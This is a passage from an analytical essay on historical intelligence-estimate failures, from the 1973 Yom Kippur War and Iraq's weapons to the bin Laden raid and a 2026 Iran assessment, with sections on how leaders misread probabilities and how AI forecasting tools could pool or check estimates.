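The commission did not excuse the generals for trusting the estimate. It held that the chief of staff should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of that week and an extensive one by Friday morning, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. In effect, the commission judged that even a low probability of attack was enough to justify calling up the reserves.

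Israelis studied this failure for decades, but Milshtein argues in *50 years and one day* (2026) that many of the same patterns, including groupthink and overconfidence in technology, returned before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. Roni Numa, a retired general who investigated the failures, also blames reliance on technology, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). Military intelligence had assumed that Hamas was pragmatic and deterred from war. An army official quoted in JNS's *There was no focal point on Oct 7* said there had been no deep discussion of the question "What if we are wrong?"

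Israeli intelligence had Hamas's attack plan, "Jericho Wall", but dismissed it as unrealistic. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures* dates its discovery to 2022, while Ynetnews' *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* dates it to 2018. In late 2022 the army assumed that Hamas could invade with about 70 fighters, according to Israel National News, but about 5,600 took part. In an email quoted by the US research institute IDA, a signals intelligence sergeant had warned senior officers that Hamas was practising the attack and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper".

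Most of these findings come from the army's investigations of itself. Lappin's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* describes the main conclusions that an expert panel published in November 2025 after surveying 25 of these investigations. On 25 November 2026, a bill to create an independent state commission passed its first vote in parliament by 65 to 50, with three more readings to come, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026).

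### Iraq, October 2002

In September 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on authorising war with Iraq, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. US intelligence agencies wrote it in about three weeks. In the first key judgment they said that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" and that, "if left unchecked, it probably will have a nuclear weapon during this ...". The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

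The nuclear judgment depended heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought the tubes were rotors for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and called the purchases "compelling evidence" of a revived enrichment programme. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories employed the government's leading centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else. Iraq had already used tubes of the same size and alloy for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy Department about the tubes and also dissented from the wider nuclear judgment, writing that Iraq's activities did not "add up to a compelling case" for a full weapons programme.

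A reader who sided with the majority because more agencies supported it might have become much less sure after asking which agency knew most about centrifuges. But that agency, the Energy Department, still accepted on other evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, so listening to the experts would not have settled the matter. Air Force intelligence disputed the claim that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons, but no agency dissented from the judgment that Iraq had such weapons.

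The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany code-named "Curveball". German intelligence passed nearly a hundred of his reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, but American analysts had no direct access to him. Analysts drafting the National Intelligence Estimate believed that other sources confirmed his account, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled one of those sources a fabricator in May 2002. Analysts kept using that source's report because nobody had attached the warning to it. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made up his story.

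Three official inquiries largely agreed on what went wrong in the analysis, though whether politics shaped the estimate was disputed. The US Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that most of the major key judgments were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports. One cause was "layering", in which analysts built new judgments on old ones without carrying forward the uncertainty. Suppose an analyst thinks it 80% likely that a factory makes chemical agent, and 80% likely that, if it does, the army has filled shells with it. The chance that both are true is 64%. A third step at 80% lowers it to 51%, but an analyst who treats each likely claim as settled before taking the next step will still call the final claim likely.

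The Robb-Silberman commission, which President Bush appointed, concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It found that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by starting from the belief that Iraq had the weapons and looking for evidence that it did not. They took missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding the weapons. The commission also found that analysts had made an error in reading satellite images. They thought activity at suspected chemical weapons sites had increased in 2002, but the United States had been photographing those sites more often, which could have produced the same impression.

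In Britain, a committee led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, traced reports on Iraq by MI6, the foreign intelligence service, back to their main sources. One source had partly been repeating what he heard from others, and another depended on a contact whose reports were open to doubt. MI6 had withdrawn a third source's reports as unreliable. The two sources who were still considered reliable had given less alarming reports than the rest. Butler's committee also thought that analysts had overcorrected after inspectors discovered in the early 1990s that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than intelligence agencies had believed.

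### Ukraine, February 2022

By February 2022 Russia had massed well over 100,000 troops near Ukraine, and US officials had been warning of an invasion for months. The estimates are still classified, so the public record is mainly what officials said. On 18 February President Biden said he was "convinced" that Vladimir Putin had "made the decision", and Russia invaded six days later.

US officials also expected Russia to win quickly. According to press reports, General Mark Milley, the country's most senior military officer, told members of Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russian forces never took the city. Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March that questioning the Ukrainians' will to fight had been "a bad assessment on my part".

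The invasion forecast drew on secret reports of Russian plans and on the visible troops. The forecast of a quick Russian victory was a different kind of judgment, because a war plan could show what Moscow expected but not whether the plan would work. Analysts could count Russian tanks much more easily than measure Ukrainian morale or Russian incompetence. Months earlier, US intelligence had overestimated how long the Afghan government would hold out against the Taliban.

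French intelligence made the opposite pair of judgments. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous" cost and that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost but wrongly inferred from it that Russia would not invade. Kent's board had made the same mistake in 1962. Leaders therefore have reason to ask separately whether an adversary's plan will succeed and whether the adversary believes it will.

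### Hindsight and selection

Investigators who review a failed estimate already know what happened. After the Cuban missile crisis, the president's intelligence advisory board listed 35 indicators that the agencies had received between May and October 1962, which together look like an obvious warning. The board acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight and had picked these examples from a great volume of reports, some of them demonstrably false. To judge an indicator's value, investigators also need to know how often it appears when no missiles are coming, and they can't learn that from the files on a single failure.

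Inquiries also rarely examine successes. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate 85–63, June 14* shows that in June 1963 US analysts judged it "unlikely" that Moscow was planning to put strategic missiles back into Cuba, though they could not altogether rule it out. The missiles did not return, and nobody appointed a commission to study why the estimate was right. Without successes for comparison, a commission may blame a method that did not cause the errors. Suppose analysts rely on precedent in 90 of 100 estimates, and 10 of the 100 turn out wrong. If precedent makes no difference to accuracy, it will appear in about nine of the 10 failures and 81 of the 90 successes. A commission that studies only the failures will find precedent in nearly all of them and may recommend that analysts stop using it.

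In 1983 a panel set up by the director of central intelligence reviewed judgments made before major historical changes. Bobby W. recounts that the panel blamed the worst errors on forecasts of a single outcome, which reflected the prevailing wisdom and a "prejudice toward continuity". Reviewing many cases is better than reviewing one, but the panel had chosen cases in which something changed. Expecting continuity will look bad in any such sample, even if it is usually right.

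It is not always clear which estimates count as failures. *On the Accuracy*, an essay from the CIA's journal, asks how large an error must be before an estimate is plainly wrong. Its example is an estimate that the Soviets will have 500 missiles of a certain type when they turn out to have 510, an error most readers would forgive. The US record on Ukraine in 2022 could count as a success or a failure, depending on the question.

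An inquiry's mandate also affects whom it blames. The Agranat Commission recommended removing the chief of staff and the head of military intelligence but found no minister directly responsible. It had decided not to rule on ministers' responsibility to parliament. JTA's *Behind the Headlines Agranat Report Seen as Whitewash of the Political Establishment* describes the criticism that followed. Disagreement over who chooses the investigators has also delayed an independent inquiry into 7 October. The Jerusalem Post's *As Israel delays a state inquiry into October 7* says Benjamin Netanyahu's government objected to a state commission partly because the president of the Supreme Court would appoint its members.

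Inquiries are most reliable when they trace something that left a record, such as a warning that appeared in the body of an estimate but not in its conclusions, or a hundred reports that came from one man. They are much less reliable when they judge whether better methods would have produced the right answer. Bobby W. complains that commissions often imply that a little more information or coordination would have been enough, though their own evidence seldom shows this.

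### Are failures inevitable?

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that some intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence about an enemy's intentions is usually ambiguous, and people have to interpret it using beliefs that have mostly served them well. Betts also thought that leaders who ignored or misused intelligence had caused more of the famous disasters than analysts had. Reforms help less than reformers hope, because fixing one error tends to encourage another. If analysts warn more readily, they will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and leaders will learn to ignore their warnings. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate to argue against every consensus, colleagues may soon treat the objections as a ritual.

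In the spring of 1973, a few months before the war, the Israeli army raised its readiness at considerable expense because Egypt seemed about to attack. Zeira maintained that war was unlikely, and no attack came. The false alarm made him more credible in October and made another costly alert harder to justify. An inquiry held that summer might have praised his judgment.

One objection to Betts is that even if failures are inevitable, some systems may fail less often than others. Betts accepted that reforms could bring modest improvements, so the disagreement is partly about how much improvement to expect. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), the political scientist Erik Dahl compared failures with attacks that intelligence had helped to stop. He found that success usually required specific warnings about a particular attack and leaders willing to listen. General warnings about a growing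 threat helped much less. If that is right, agencies may gain more by collecting precise information than by reforming how analysts think. However, Israeli officers did not believe the Jericho Wall plan, even though it was very precise.

In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) and the book *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Robert Jervis, who also studied the CIA's failure to foresee the 1979 Iranian revolution, accepted many of the official criticisms of the intelligence on Iraq. But he rejected the assumption that a wrong answer must have come from bad reasoning. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, hidden programmes from inspectors and endured years of sanctions instead of cooperating fully. The simplest explanation was that it still had something to hide. Jervis argued that better analysts would have been less certain but would probably still have judged it likely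 that Iraq had active weapons programmes.

The record partly supports this. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on nuclear weapons but not on chemical and biological ones, and the intelligence services of several countries that opposed the war also suspected Iraq of having them. Saddam Hussein had given up the weapons but, strangely, wanted Iran to think he might still have them.

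But a less certain estimate could have mattered a great deal. A leader who would go to war only if the chance of Iraqi weapons were above 80% would act on an estimate of 95% and wait at 60%. Jervis's argument is also weaker for March 2003 than for October 2002. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections without finding the stockpiles. On 7 March, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Suppose that analysts put the chance of weapons at 70% before the inspections, and that inspectors had a 60% chance of finding something if weapons existed. Finding nothing should then have lowered the estimate to about 48%. The US agencies did not revise the NIE before the war.

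### Precedent in an AI forecast

AI systems learn from records of the past, and base rates are often the best place to start a forecast. They are most likely to mislead when an adversary does something for the first time. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts the chance of an event that has never happened in n earlier opportunities at

1/(n + 2)

If an adversary has held back in ten earlier crises, Laplace's rule of succession gives about an 8% chance that it won't hold back in the next one. That chance would easily justify a reconnaissance flight. The rule assumes that the underlying chance has stayed the same, but Soviet leaders had a new ally to protect in 1962 and Sadat had changed his war aims by 1973, so their old records had become less relevant.

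An official can ask an AI system for the precedents behind its forecast, and then for reasons this adversary might see the situation differently. In the Cuban case, that would have meant asking how else Moscow might deter an invasion. This should help identify the kind of move that Kent's analysts missed, though a system that can describe an unusual plan may still give it too low a probability.

AI systems have an advantage in revising forecasts because they can repeat them every hour. Kent explained that his office would not normally reopen an estimate just to change "probably" to "almost certainly", because it would then be reopening estimates almost every day. But in October 1973 the Israelis had new information and kept fitting it to the same assumption. An AI system could do the same with each hourly forecast, and the unchanged number might reassure people.

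### Many reports from one source

Curveball's reports show why the number of reports is a poor measure of evidence. Suppose a leader starts with even odds that Iraq has mobile weapons laboratories, and that a report of such laboratories is three times as likely if they exist as if they don't. Four independent reports would raise the odds to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%. If all four repeat one engineer's story, the odds should rise only to 3 to 1, or 75%. They should rise less if nobody has met him and he may be lying.

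An AI system that searches the news can easily count one source as several, because twenty articles about a troop movement may all derive from one official's remark. The overlap is even harder to detect in secret reports. Agencies hide the identities of their sources even from many of their own analysts, so two reports from the same person may describe their source differently. A model cannot detect the overlap if the information is missing from its files. Someone with access to the sources has to label it and make sure that a warning such as "fabricator" stays attached to every copy of a report.

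Asking several models does not necessarily solve the problem. Models from different companies train on much of the same text, and an agency may give them all the same file. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If n forecasts have errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two errors is r, the error variance of their average, as a share of one forecast's error variance, is

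(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

If five models are independent, the correlation between their errors, r, is 0, and the average of their forecasts has a fifth of the error variance of a single model. If r is 0.8, the average still has 84% of that variance, so the other four models add very little, although five matching answers look far more convincing than one.

The Agranat Commission noted that in 1973 only one body in Israel evaluated intelligence, so the cabinet received a single view. By 2023 more organisations were assessing Hamas, but this did not help because they shared an assumption. The Jerusalem Post reports that the army, the Shin Bet security service and the political leadership all failed to consider a mass invasion.

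A more useful test is to remove a source and run the forecast again. If a model gives a 90% chance that mobile laboratories exist, an analyst can delete everything that came from Curveball and see whether the figure falls to 85% or to 40%. Repeating this for each major source would have taken a human team days in 2002, but a model could do it in minutes. The analyst can also give two models different evidence, such as satellite images without the human reports, so that agreement between them is stronger evidence. Neither test exposes an assumption that every source and every model shares. In 1973 an Israeli analyst could have deleted any single report and still concluded that Egypt would wait for its aircraft before attacking.

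## How leaders have read, misread and set aside estimates

Even a sound estimate is of little use to a leader who misreads it or never sees it. Evidence of how leaders used estimates comes from memoirs, declassified memoranda and press reports, and it has more gaps than the evidence of how analysts wrote them. Presidents don't have to record the reasons for their decisions, and the people who later describe those reasons often have reputations to protect.

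### "A fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

In early 1961 the CIA was training about a thousand Cuban exiles to land in Cuba and set off a revolt against Fidel Castro. President Kennedy, who had just taken office, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to assess the plan. On 3 February they replied that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success" (*Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, in the State Department's series Foreign Relations of the United States).

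Friedman and colleagues recount that the report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, said years later that the Chiefs had privately put the chance at about 30% and expected readers to understand "a fair chance" as "not too good". Kennedy took the phrase to mean that the odds were favourable. In 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures.

The 30% figure comes from Gray's memory, since the Chiefs' written conclusions contain no number. Those conclusions gave Kennedy some reason for optimism, with a "favorable assessment" of the chance of initial military success. But the Chiefs also wrote that the Cuban army could eventually overcome the landing force unless there was a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements arrived. If they thought the landing was 75% likely to succeed, and an uprising 40% likely if it did, the chance of overthrowing Castro would be 30%. A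 reader who remembered only the word "favorable" would have something like 75% in mind.

The caveats could easily get lost when advisers briefed the president. Five days later his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told him that the Defense Department and the CIA "now feel quite enthusiastic", according to a chronology quoted by the A-Mark Foundation.

Nobody seems to have estimated the chance of an uprising, although the whole plan depended on one. After the invasion failed, a committee under General Maxwell Taylor asked whether there had been a formal estimate. The *Memorandum for the Record* of that meeting, in the same State Department series, records a witness citing a paper that put the number of active rebels at 2,500 to 3,000 and potential supporters at 20,000. Even if those figures were right, the chance of a revolt could have been anywhere from 5% to 80%. A witness also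 said that the exiles, who held the beachhead for less than three days, would have had to hold it for about a week to provoke enough of an uprising.

The Chiefs' assessment of "a fair chance" also applied to a different landing place, near the town of Trinidad and close to the Escambray mountains. Kennedy wanted a less conspicuous operation, so in mid-March the CIA moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, about 100 miles to the west. The Chiefs called the new plan "feasible" but still thought Trinidad offered better prospects, according to the series' *Summary of Print Volume X*. The Taylor committee heard that the Chiefs had spent about an hour comparing the options.

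At Trinidad, a defeated force could have escaped into the mountains and joined the guerrillas there. On 29 March Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, told Kennedy that if the Bay of Pigs landing failed, the whole force would have to withdraw. Yet in May Kennedy told the committee he had thought the chance of "some success" was fairly good because the men could become guerrillas, according to Admiral Arleigh Burke's record. CIA officials instead assumed that Kennedy would send American aircraft if the landing ran into trouble, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Bay of Pigs Invasion* explains.

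A CIA account of the Bay of Pigs invasion cites the historian Piero Gleijeses, who compared the White House and the agency to ships passing in the night. Giving the chance of success as 30% instead of "fair" would have made the odds clear, but Kennedy and his advisers would still have needed to agree on what counted as success.

It is hard to know whether the figure would have stopped him. Under the decision-threshold formula, a 30% chance of success justifies an invasion only if leaving Castro in power is at least 2.3 times as bad as a failed attempt to remove him. Kennedy might have believed it was. He also told the committee that he had felt pressure to use the exiles before the rainy season rather than bring them home, where they would complain that he had abandoned them. He later grumbled that all the military experts and the CIA had assured him the plan would work. But the chairman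 of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and several of Kennedy's own officials had told him they opposed it.

### What Iran halted in 2003

In December 2007 the Bush administration published the key judgments of the National Intelligence Estimate on Iran. In the first sentence, analysts judged with high confidence that Iran had "halted its nuclear weapons program" in the autumn of 2003. A footnote defined the program as weapon design and secret work on uranium, excluding Iran's declared uranium enrichment.

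Iran was still enriching uranium at its Natanz plant. The same kind of centrifuge can make fuel for a power station or, if operators keep enriching, material for a bomb. Producing that material is generally the hardest part of building one. Further down in the estimate, analysts wrote that Iran would probably be able to make enough of it between 2010 and 2015, close to their 2005 view. The estimate therefore gave little reason to revise views of how soon Iran could have a bomb, but few people who heard the headline would have guessed this.

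People who opposed a war welcomed the headline. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said it should help to defuse the crisis, and Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, declared victory. John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, objected that the line between civilian and military enrichment was artificial. President Bush wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), that the estimate "tied my hands on the military side". This is good evidence that he thought the headline had damaged the public case for a strike, but weaker evidence that he would otherwise have ordered one, since he was already fighting two wars and may have wanted to justify his inaction in the memoir.

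Some critics believe that the analysts intended this effect. Michael Rubin, a former Pentagon official, argues in the Middle East Forum's *The Intelligence Community Fails on Iran* (2026) that they reversed their earlier finding by changing a definition, to keep Bush from acting on it. The definition did make the change look larger, but American newspapers reported at the time that the agencies had also obtained new evidence, including notes in which Iranian officers complained about the halt. The judgment has held up better than its wording. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003 and had continued only some of the work afterwards. But Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told senators two months after publication that he would now describe the programme differently, because weapon design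 was probably its least significant part.

The drafters had some excuse, because they were writing for officials who already knew about Natanz and they did not expect the public to read their work. But "halted" was also an oddly certain word for a judgment based on secret sources. In *Looking at the Fine Print*, Wheaton, a former professor of intelligence studies, criticises other sentences in the estimate for sounding too certain. He recalls a student's finding that, over about 40 years, statements worded as probabilities were right about 75% of the time, and those worded as certainties only about half the time. He was quoting the figures from memory, and the two groups may have covered questions of different difficulty.

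### The chances that bin Laden was in Abbottabad

By the spring of 2011 the CIA had followed a suspected courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and thought Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, might be living there. President Obama asked his advisers how likely this was. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) takes their answers from the journalist Mark Bowden's book on the raid. The leader of the CIA team said 95%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. Most people said about 80%, and a few went as low as 40% or even 30%. Obama called it "a flip of the coin". He later complained that these were "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

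Friedman and Zeckhauser object that nothing in the advisers' answers pointed to 50%. They compare the problem to drawing a marble from one of two urns. Red marbles make up 40% of one urn and 80% of the other, and you can't tell which is which. Your chance of drawing red is half of 40% plus half of 80%, or 60%. Anyone who says 50% is treating the first urn as more likely, although they have no reason to. By the same method, four equally credible estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% combine to give

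(40 + 60 + 80 + 95)/4 ≈ 69%

The estimates probably did not deserve equal weight. The lowest came from a "Red Team", a group whose job was to argue against the consensus, and the highest came from the man who had led the search. The table shows what happens if a leader discounts one or both.

| Weight given to the four estimates | Combined chance |
|---|---|
| All equal | 69% |
| Half weight for 40% and 95% | 69% |
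| 40% left out | 78% |
| 40% and 95% left out | 70% |
| Three-quarters of the weight on 40%, the rest shared equally | 50% |

Obama could have arrived at 50% only by giving the Red Team about three times as much weight as everyone else combined. Friedman similarly complained in a radio interview carried by WUSF (2014) that the lowest estimates were also the least credible.

The difference between 50% and 69% could have changed the decision. If raiding the wrong house would have been 1.5 times as harmful as letting bin Laden escape, the raid was justified only if bin Laden was at least 60% likely to be there. Obama should then have waited at 50% and acted at 69%. If the two errors were equally harmful, the threshold was 50%, and he could have acted on either figure. Obama ordered the raid, and US forces found and killed bin Laden. That result is only slight evidence for the higher estimate,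 favouring it over the lower one by about 1.4 to 1.

In *The Point Of Probabilities*, the economist John Kay argues that this criticism misreads Obama. On his reading, Obama said "50-50" to acknowledge that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not to state a probability of 0.5. Kay may well be right about the remark, since Obama also warned against claiming "any greater certainty than that". But Obama still had to judge whether the chance was high enough to go ahead. If he would have called off the raid at 10%, he was using a threshold, even if he never put a number on it.

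People often lean towards caution when they face a range of probabilities, and Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this raises some estimates and lowers others. A cautious leader lowers the chance of finding bin Laden, to avoid a failed raid, but would raise the chance of a terrorist attack. The same four estimates could become 50% in one meeting and 80% in the next. Caution belongs in the judgment of consequences, where a leader can openly weigh harms such as a dead hostage or a broken alliance.

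Obama also had to decide how long to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to say how much an estimate might change with more time. They imagine two reports that both put the chance that bin Laden is in the compound at 70%. In the first, analysts have run out of ways to investigate, and in a month they will be equally likely to say 60%, 70% or 80%. In the second, there is a 35% chance of proving that he is there, a 15% chance of proving that he isn't, and a 50% chance of learning nothing.

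With the 60% threshold, waiting a month gains nothing in the first case, because no possible new estimate would be low enough to stop the raid. In the second case, if bin Laden does not leave in the meantime, waiting halves the expected harm from 0.45 to 0.225, on a scale where letting him escape counts as 1. A president cannot tell which case he is in from the traditional labels of "low" and "moderate" confidence.

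Friedman and Zeckhauser's advice to give the leader one combined figure goes too far if it means leaving out the disagreement. In the Iraq estimate of 2002, an average would have hidden the Energy Department's dissent about the aluminium tubes. Someone also has to choose how much weight each view gets, and Friedman and Zeckhauser admit that any choice will be contentious. Morell told Bowden that the advisers had all seen the same intelligence and differed because of past experience. His own experience included the mistaken case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A president could reasonably treat that experience as a bias or as a lesson, so it helps to know where Morell's 60% came from.

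### Iran, February 2026

In February 2026 the National Intelligence Council finished a classified assessment of how an attack on Iran would affect its government. The council judged that neither limited airstrikes nor a long campaign was likely to lead to a new government, even if the attackers killed Iran's leaders, according to two people cited in *U.S. intel assessment* (Price and Jalonick, 2026). It expected the establishment to keep the existing system in place if the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died, and saw no united opposition ready to take over.

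The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, about a week after the council finished its assessment. An Israeli strike killed Khamenei on the first day. On 8 March senior clerics chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him, much as the council had expected. But the war was only nine days old, and it was too early to tell what a long campaign would achieve.

The White House would not say whether President Trump had seen the assessment, so the public record does not show whether he rejected the council's view, never received it, or accepted it and attacked for other reasons. According to *The Washington Post*, as relayed in The Times of Israel's *US intel assessment before war said assault on Iran unlikely to topple* (2026), his spokeswoman listed the aims as destroying Iran's missiles and navy, ending its ability to arm allied groups and keeping it from getting a nuclear weapon. A low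 chance of regime change has little bearing on those aims. But Trump also said that he wanted a new government, and both he and the Israeli prime minister called on the regime's opponents to seize the opportunity. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares Trump to Kennedy and suggests that he too failed to ask hard questions about what might go wrong. That may be true, but it is an inference from what was public by then.

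In his Middle East Forum article, Rubin attacks the council's assessment as well as the 2007 estimate. He thinks officials leaked the assessment to embarrass the president, and he dismisses the idea that it represents 18 agencies, arguing that Coast Guard intelligence has little to contribute on bunkers in Iran. He is right that the number of agencies is poor evidence. He also says that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency failed to foresee Iranian attacks on countries from Cyprus to Oman. If so, they made a serious mistake, but on a different question, and he offers no argument that the regime was likely to fall. His more interesting complaint is that the leak encouraged Iran's leaders to hold out. If it did, the leak made the forecast more likely to come true, and the regime's survival would be weaker evidence that the council had judged well.

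Leaders can also be right to act when success is unlikely. Suppose that a new government in Iran would be worth 10 units to a president, and that a long campaign does 1 unit of harm whatever happens but raises the chance of a new government from 10% to 25%. The expected benefit is 15% of 10, or 1.5 units, so the campaign is worthwhile even though it will probably fail. If the chance without the campaign were 20%, the expected benefit would be only 0.5 units and the campaign would be a mistake.

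The chance of change without an attack therefore matters as much as the chance with one, but neither news account mentions a figure for it. That chance was not obviously negligible, since Iran had just seen mass protests in which its forces killed thousands of people. The *Post* also reported that the council did not appear to have examined a ground operation or an offensive by Kurdish militias, so a president considering either would have needed a new forecast.

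### What to ask an AI system for

An agency can ask several AI models the same question in a few minutes and show an official all the answers. If five models put the chance that a terrorist leader is in a house at 30%, 60%, 80%, 80% and 95%, the official faces a spread of estimates like the one Obama faced, and may also decide that nobody knows. Software can prevent this by showing the average, 69%, above the individual answers.

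The average should appear with the spread of answers, because five answers of 69% would produce the same figure. If the models are equally credible and there is no time to learn more, the official should make the same choice whether they agree or not. But the wide spread suggests that one model may have read an intercepted phone call differently from the rest, and someone should check this before the helicopters leave. If an analyst told one of the models to argue against the others, its objections are worth reading but its number should stay out of the average.

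Averaging also assumes that the forecasters saw the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% estimate that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises her estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises his to 40%. The average is 35%, but each would go higher after hearing what the other knows. If the two discoveries are independent, the combined chance is about 84%. An agency that gives two models different files as a check on its sources should therefore give a third model both files instead of averaging the first two answers.

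Definitions matter as much in AI forecasts as they did in the 2007 estimate on Iran. A model might put the chance that Iran has a "nuclear weapons programme" at 15% or 90%, depending on whether the phrase includes enrichment at declared plants. The definition has to be in the same sentence as the number, because busy readers skip footnotes.

A forecast of an event also differs from a forecast of what an action will achieve. Suppose there is a 69% chance that bin Laden is in the house, and that a raid would catch him 80% of the time if he is. The raid then has only a 55% chance of success. If a failed raid would let him escape and also do further harm 1.5 times as great as the harm of his escape, the raid needs a 60% chance of success to be worthwhile. An official who compared the 69% with that threshold would wrongly order the raid.

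The question "Will Iran's government fall this year?" has a similar problem when the reader is a president deciding whether to attack. If a model estimates a 50% chance of an attack, and puts the chance of the government falling at 25% with an attack and 10% without one, its overall forecast should be 17.5%. That figure is wrong for either choice, so the president needs the 25% and 10% estimates separately.

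Even those two forecasts can mislead if the model draws them directly from past cases. Governments may prefer to attack regimes that already look weak, and some of those regimes would have fallen anyway. A model that compares attacked countries with countries that were not attacked could then wrongly attribute those collapses to the bombing. An official can ask which past cases the model used, and whether protests or a split in the army had begun before the first strike.

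## Political pressure on estimates

A president may misread an estimate without changing its text, but other officials have tried to influence what analysts write, who writes it and how much of it the public sees.

The bluntest form of political pressure is a direct order. In 1969 an aide to the defence secretary told Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, that a paragraph on Soviet missile plans in an estimate contradicted the secretary's public position, and Helms deleted it. Officials can also punish the people who write estimates. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, revoked the security clearances of 37 people, accusing them of politicizing intelligence, among other things. One of them, a 41-year intelligence veteran, recalls in The Steady State's *Purged by Tweet* hearing the news from a colleague who had seen Gabbard's post on X.

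An official who dislikes an intelligence estimate can ask analysts to redo it, as Gabbard's office did with a memorandum on Venezuela in 2025, or set up a rival team, as the CIA did in 1976. Officials can also publish only the parts of an estimate that suit them. In October 2002 the CIA released a public paper on Iraq's weapons that left out most of the caveats and dissents in the classified estimate.

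Leaders may not need to apply pressure if analysts can guess what they want. In February 2003, a Defense Department official who had met Curveball, the source for Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories, warned a CIA manager that Curveball might be unreliable. The manager replied that the war would happen anyway and that the people in charge "probably aren't terribly interested in whether Curveball knows what he's talking about".

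### Team B

In the mid-1970s many American conservatives thought that National Intelligence Estimates understated the threat from Soviet nuclear forces. The president's intelligence advisory board, which had reviewed the Cuban failure, also found weaknesses in the estimates. In April 1976 the board proposed an experiment in "competitive analysis", according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*.

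The CIA's top analysts argued against the idea, but George H. W. Bush, who then ran the agency, approved it in May. Sixteen outside experts received the same secret data as the government's analysts, according to Military Wiki's *Team B*. One group studied Soviet low-altitude air defences, another studied Soviet missile accuracy, and a third studied Soviet strategic policy and objectives. The historian Richard Pipes chaired the third group, which is the one people usually mean by "Team B".

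In Team B's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), Pipes and his colleagues argued that US analysts counted weapons carefully but wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. They believed Moscow wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win such a war. An internal CIA review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, accepted that the agencies put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. But the reviewer thought that Team B had documented its case poorly, and that its charge of consistent underestimation was "far too simplistic".

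Team B's specific claims have held up worse than its criticism of method. Its members thought the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was roughly 235. They also suggested that the Soviets might have deployed a way of detecting submarines without using sound, despite finding no evidence that they had. In 1989 the CIA reviewed its forecasts since the mid-1970s and found that it had repeatedly overestimated how fast Moscow would modernise its nuclear forces, so on that question Team B had been pushing the estimates in the wrong direction.

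Team B also helped spread the fear that Moscow was seeking the ability to destroy US nuclear forces in a first strike. The physicist Pavel Podvig argues in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that the outcome of such an attack would have been too uncertain to bring Moscow much political gain. Ten years after the exercise, Pipes defended it in an essay, *Team B*. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of Team B's report and contends that US analysts still make some of the mistakes the report describes.

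The Senate committee declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. It considered outside review legitimate, but objected that the team on objectives represented "only one segment" of opinion. This is a serious flaw even if every member was sincere. Suppose experts known for their alarm about Moscow would report a grave threat 95% of the time if it existed and 90% of the time if it did not. A reader who thought the threat 50% likely should raise that only to about 51% after hearing their conclusion. Their arguments might still be very useful, since a reader can check those separately.

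### Iraq, 2002–03

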